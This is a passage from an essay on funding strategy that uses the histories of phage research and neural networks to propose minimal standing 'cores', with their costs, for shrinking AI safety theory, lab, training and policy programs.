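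Western interest in phages returned because bacteria were becoming resistant to antibiotics. Some of the new work started without help from Tbilisi. Carl Merril at the US National Institutes of Health bred phages that stayed longer in mice, and told the founder of one American company that doctors had used phages in the 1930s. But the Georgians had decades of recent experience with human patients, which the Americans couldn't get from old papers. They shared much of it with a Seattle company, which then closed its Tbilisi affiliate almost as soon as it opened. The core was useful to the field, but the people who had maintained it got little in return.

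*Past and Future of Phage Therapy and Phage-Derived Proteins* describes another survivor besides the Eliava Institute, a Polish institute that had kept up phage research and opened a treatment unit in 2005. The medical case for phages is still unsettled. One Georgian infectious disease specialist told JAMnews that she doesn't prescribe them because there isn't enough evidence that they work.

These two programs are well known because they recovered. Surviving at a small size seems to be much more common than growing back. Georgia alone still had more than 60 Soviet-era scientific institutes in 2017, and the Eliava Institute describes its own recovery as one of a few hopeful stories among them.

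A core can also preserve the wrong skill. In the 1980s and 1990s several teams designed special chips for neural networks, and Hooker calls some of them promising but short-lived. A funder who had kept those designers employed until 2012 would have seen neural networks succeed on hardware made for games instead. On the other hand, Charles Babbage's ideas for a programmable computer were lost when he died in 1871, and engineers rediscovered them about a century after he had them. Ideas can come back without a core, but the wait may be far too long for AI safety.

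### Cores for four kinds of program

Nobody has tested different kinds of core in AI safety, so these designs are proposals. They follow from the regrowth formula, the cost estimates above and the two histories.

| Program | Keep | Drop | Expand when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory agenda | Three researchers, one of whom could lead, and a yearly workshop with former members | Separate director and office, side projects | The chance of short timelines falls to about 50%, or governments slow AI development |
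| Empirical lab | Four people who rerun the main experiments on each important new model | Owned computers, large new experiments | A new kind of model defeats existing safeguards, or a company offers more access than four people can use |
| Training program | Three staff, the network of mentors and one cohort of ten a year | Other cohorts, large computing allowances, extra offices | Safety groups have funded jobs they can't fill |
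| Policy team | Two people for each government it works with, and a list of people who could join at short notice | Long reports, events, general publicity | A government schedules a decision the team could affect |

The three theorists should work on one problem closely enough to find errors in each other's proofs, since three people on three problems would preserve much less shared judgment. One of them should also supervise a student or visiting fellow so the group can still train people. The full group is worth roughly what it costs at even odds, so 50% is a sensible point to expand.

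An empirical lab should be able to grow quickly because it can hire engineers from the software industry and use AI to write much of its code. If it doubled every year, a core of four could grow to 15 people within two years. The hardest person to replace is the one who knows which experiment would persuade an AI company. Rerunning experiments on new models keeps the tests current and gives companies a reason to keep granting access. Including $192,000 of computing and an 11% hosting charge, this core would cost about $1.3 million a year, so it would save money only in a program with a budget several times that size.

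A training program can shrink further than a lab because its scarcest people, the mentors, are usually employed by other organizations. MATS draws its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute, METR and other groups. If the program closed, they would keep their jobs, though they might promise their time to another program. Three staff at $150,000 each and ten fellows at about $30,000 each would cost $750,000 a year before hosting charges.

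Closing training programs also affects every other core, because training programs supply the newcomers that other programs need to grow. If the loss cut a program's growth from 100% a year to 21%, the program would need a core of 28 people instead of 7 to reach fifty in three years. A funder who supports several programs should therefore decide what to do about training before setting the size of the other cores.

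For policy work, the formula requires a core nearly as large as the full team. A team may have only three months between learning about a government decision and the decision itself. If it can double in a year, it can grow by only 19% in three months, so a team that will need six people must already have more than five. Instead of keeping that many, the funder could keep a list of people in other jobs who have agreed in advance to help. Two permanent staff could maintain the list and keep up relations with officials. They should be able to cover for each other, because officials tend to trust a particular person more than an organization.

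### Alternatives to a standing team

The cheapest substitute for the theory group's core is probably a version of what CIFAR did. Suppose the funder closes the group but spends $250,000 a year to keep its eight former theorists involved part-time, with $20,000 for each theorist and $90,000 for two week-long workshops. If this would bring most of them back when she needed them, restarting might take nine months instead of three years. With a 10% chance each year of needing the group, and a loss of $3 million for each year of delay, the time saved would be worth an expected $675,000 a year. The arrangement would therefore be worth its cost if it had more than a 37% chance of working.

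Relying on affiliates could fail if their employers object, or if a theorist who joins an AI company isn't free to discuss what she is learning there. Two weeks of meetings a year also may not keep affiliates' judgment sharp unless they do related work in between. CIFAR's members mostly had jobs in which they could go on studying neural networks. Affiliates are therefore a better substitute for a core if the former staff have moved to universities than if they have taken unrelated industry jobs.

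A three-month fellowship can bring in a new person for perhaps $30,000 if the work needs little computing. Fellowships alone don't preserve much, since a fellow learns a research agenda from someone who already knows it. They would add more alongside a network of affiliates, who could take turns supervising the fellows.

The funder could also move theorists onto her evaluation team and let them spend a fifth of their time on the old agenda. For three people, this would cost about $150,000 a year in evaluation time. The main risk is that they gradually lose this time to evaluation deadlines, so one protected week in every five would probably work better than one day a week.

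This only works if the priority work uses the skill she wants to keep. Building surface ships didn't keep Barrow's workers in practice at building submarines. The Georgian researchers had a better arrangement, because preparing phages for patients used much of the same knowledge as studying them. Theorists would stay in practice by working out what an evaluation result proves about a model, but not by spending their days running standard tests.

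### Who leaves a shrinking program

There is some evidence for the common objection that an underfunded core loses its best people first, since they get the best offers, and keeps those with nowhere else to go. When Osborne visited Tbilisi, everyone in one freezing laboratory was a woman, and a researcher explained that the men "naturally move on to better things". Several Georgians were already working for Intralytix in Baltimore. The people who leave often have the most choices, but they aren't always the best. The women who stayed included senior researchers who had spent most of their careers on phages.

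The funder can make this worse by spreading her money thinly. With $750,000 for salaries, she could pay five theorists $150,000 each or three theorists their present $250,000. Paying five keeps more people at first, but the pay cut gives them all a reason to leave, and the two with the best offers will probably go within months. She should choose the people the program most needs, pay them fully and promise them at least two years.

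She should also plan for when the program becomes popular again. She could promise $100,000 to each of the three theorists who is still there when she expands the group. With a 10% chance of expanding each year, that would cost her at most $30,000 a year on average. The bonus might persuade someone to stay through the first year of hiring, when the group would most need experienced people, though it wouldn't match an offer like the one Google made Hinton.

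Sometimes even full pay won't be enough. If the two people who matter most can earn twice as much at an AI company and want to go, a core of their former colleagues may preserve little more than the group's name. She would do better to close the group, keep the archive and offer part-time fellowships to the two who left.
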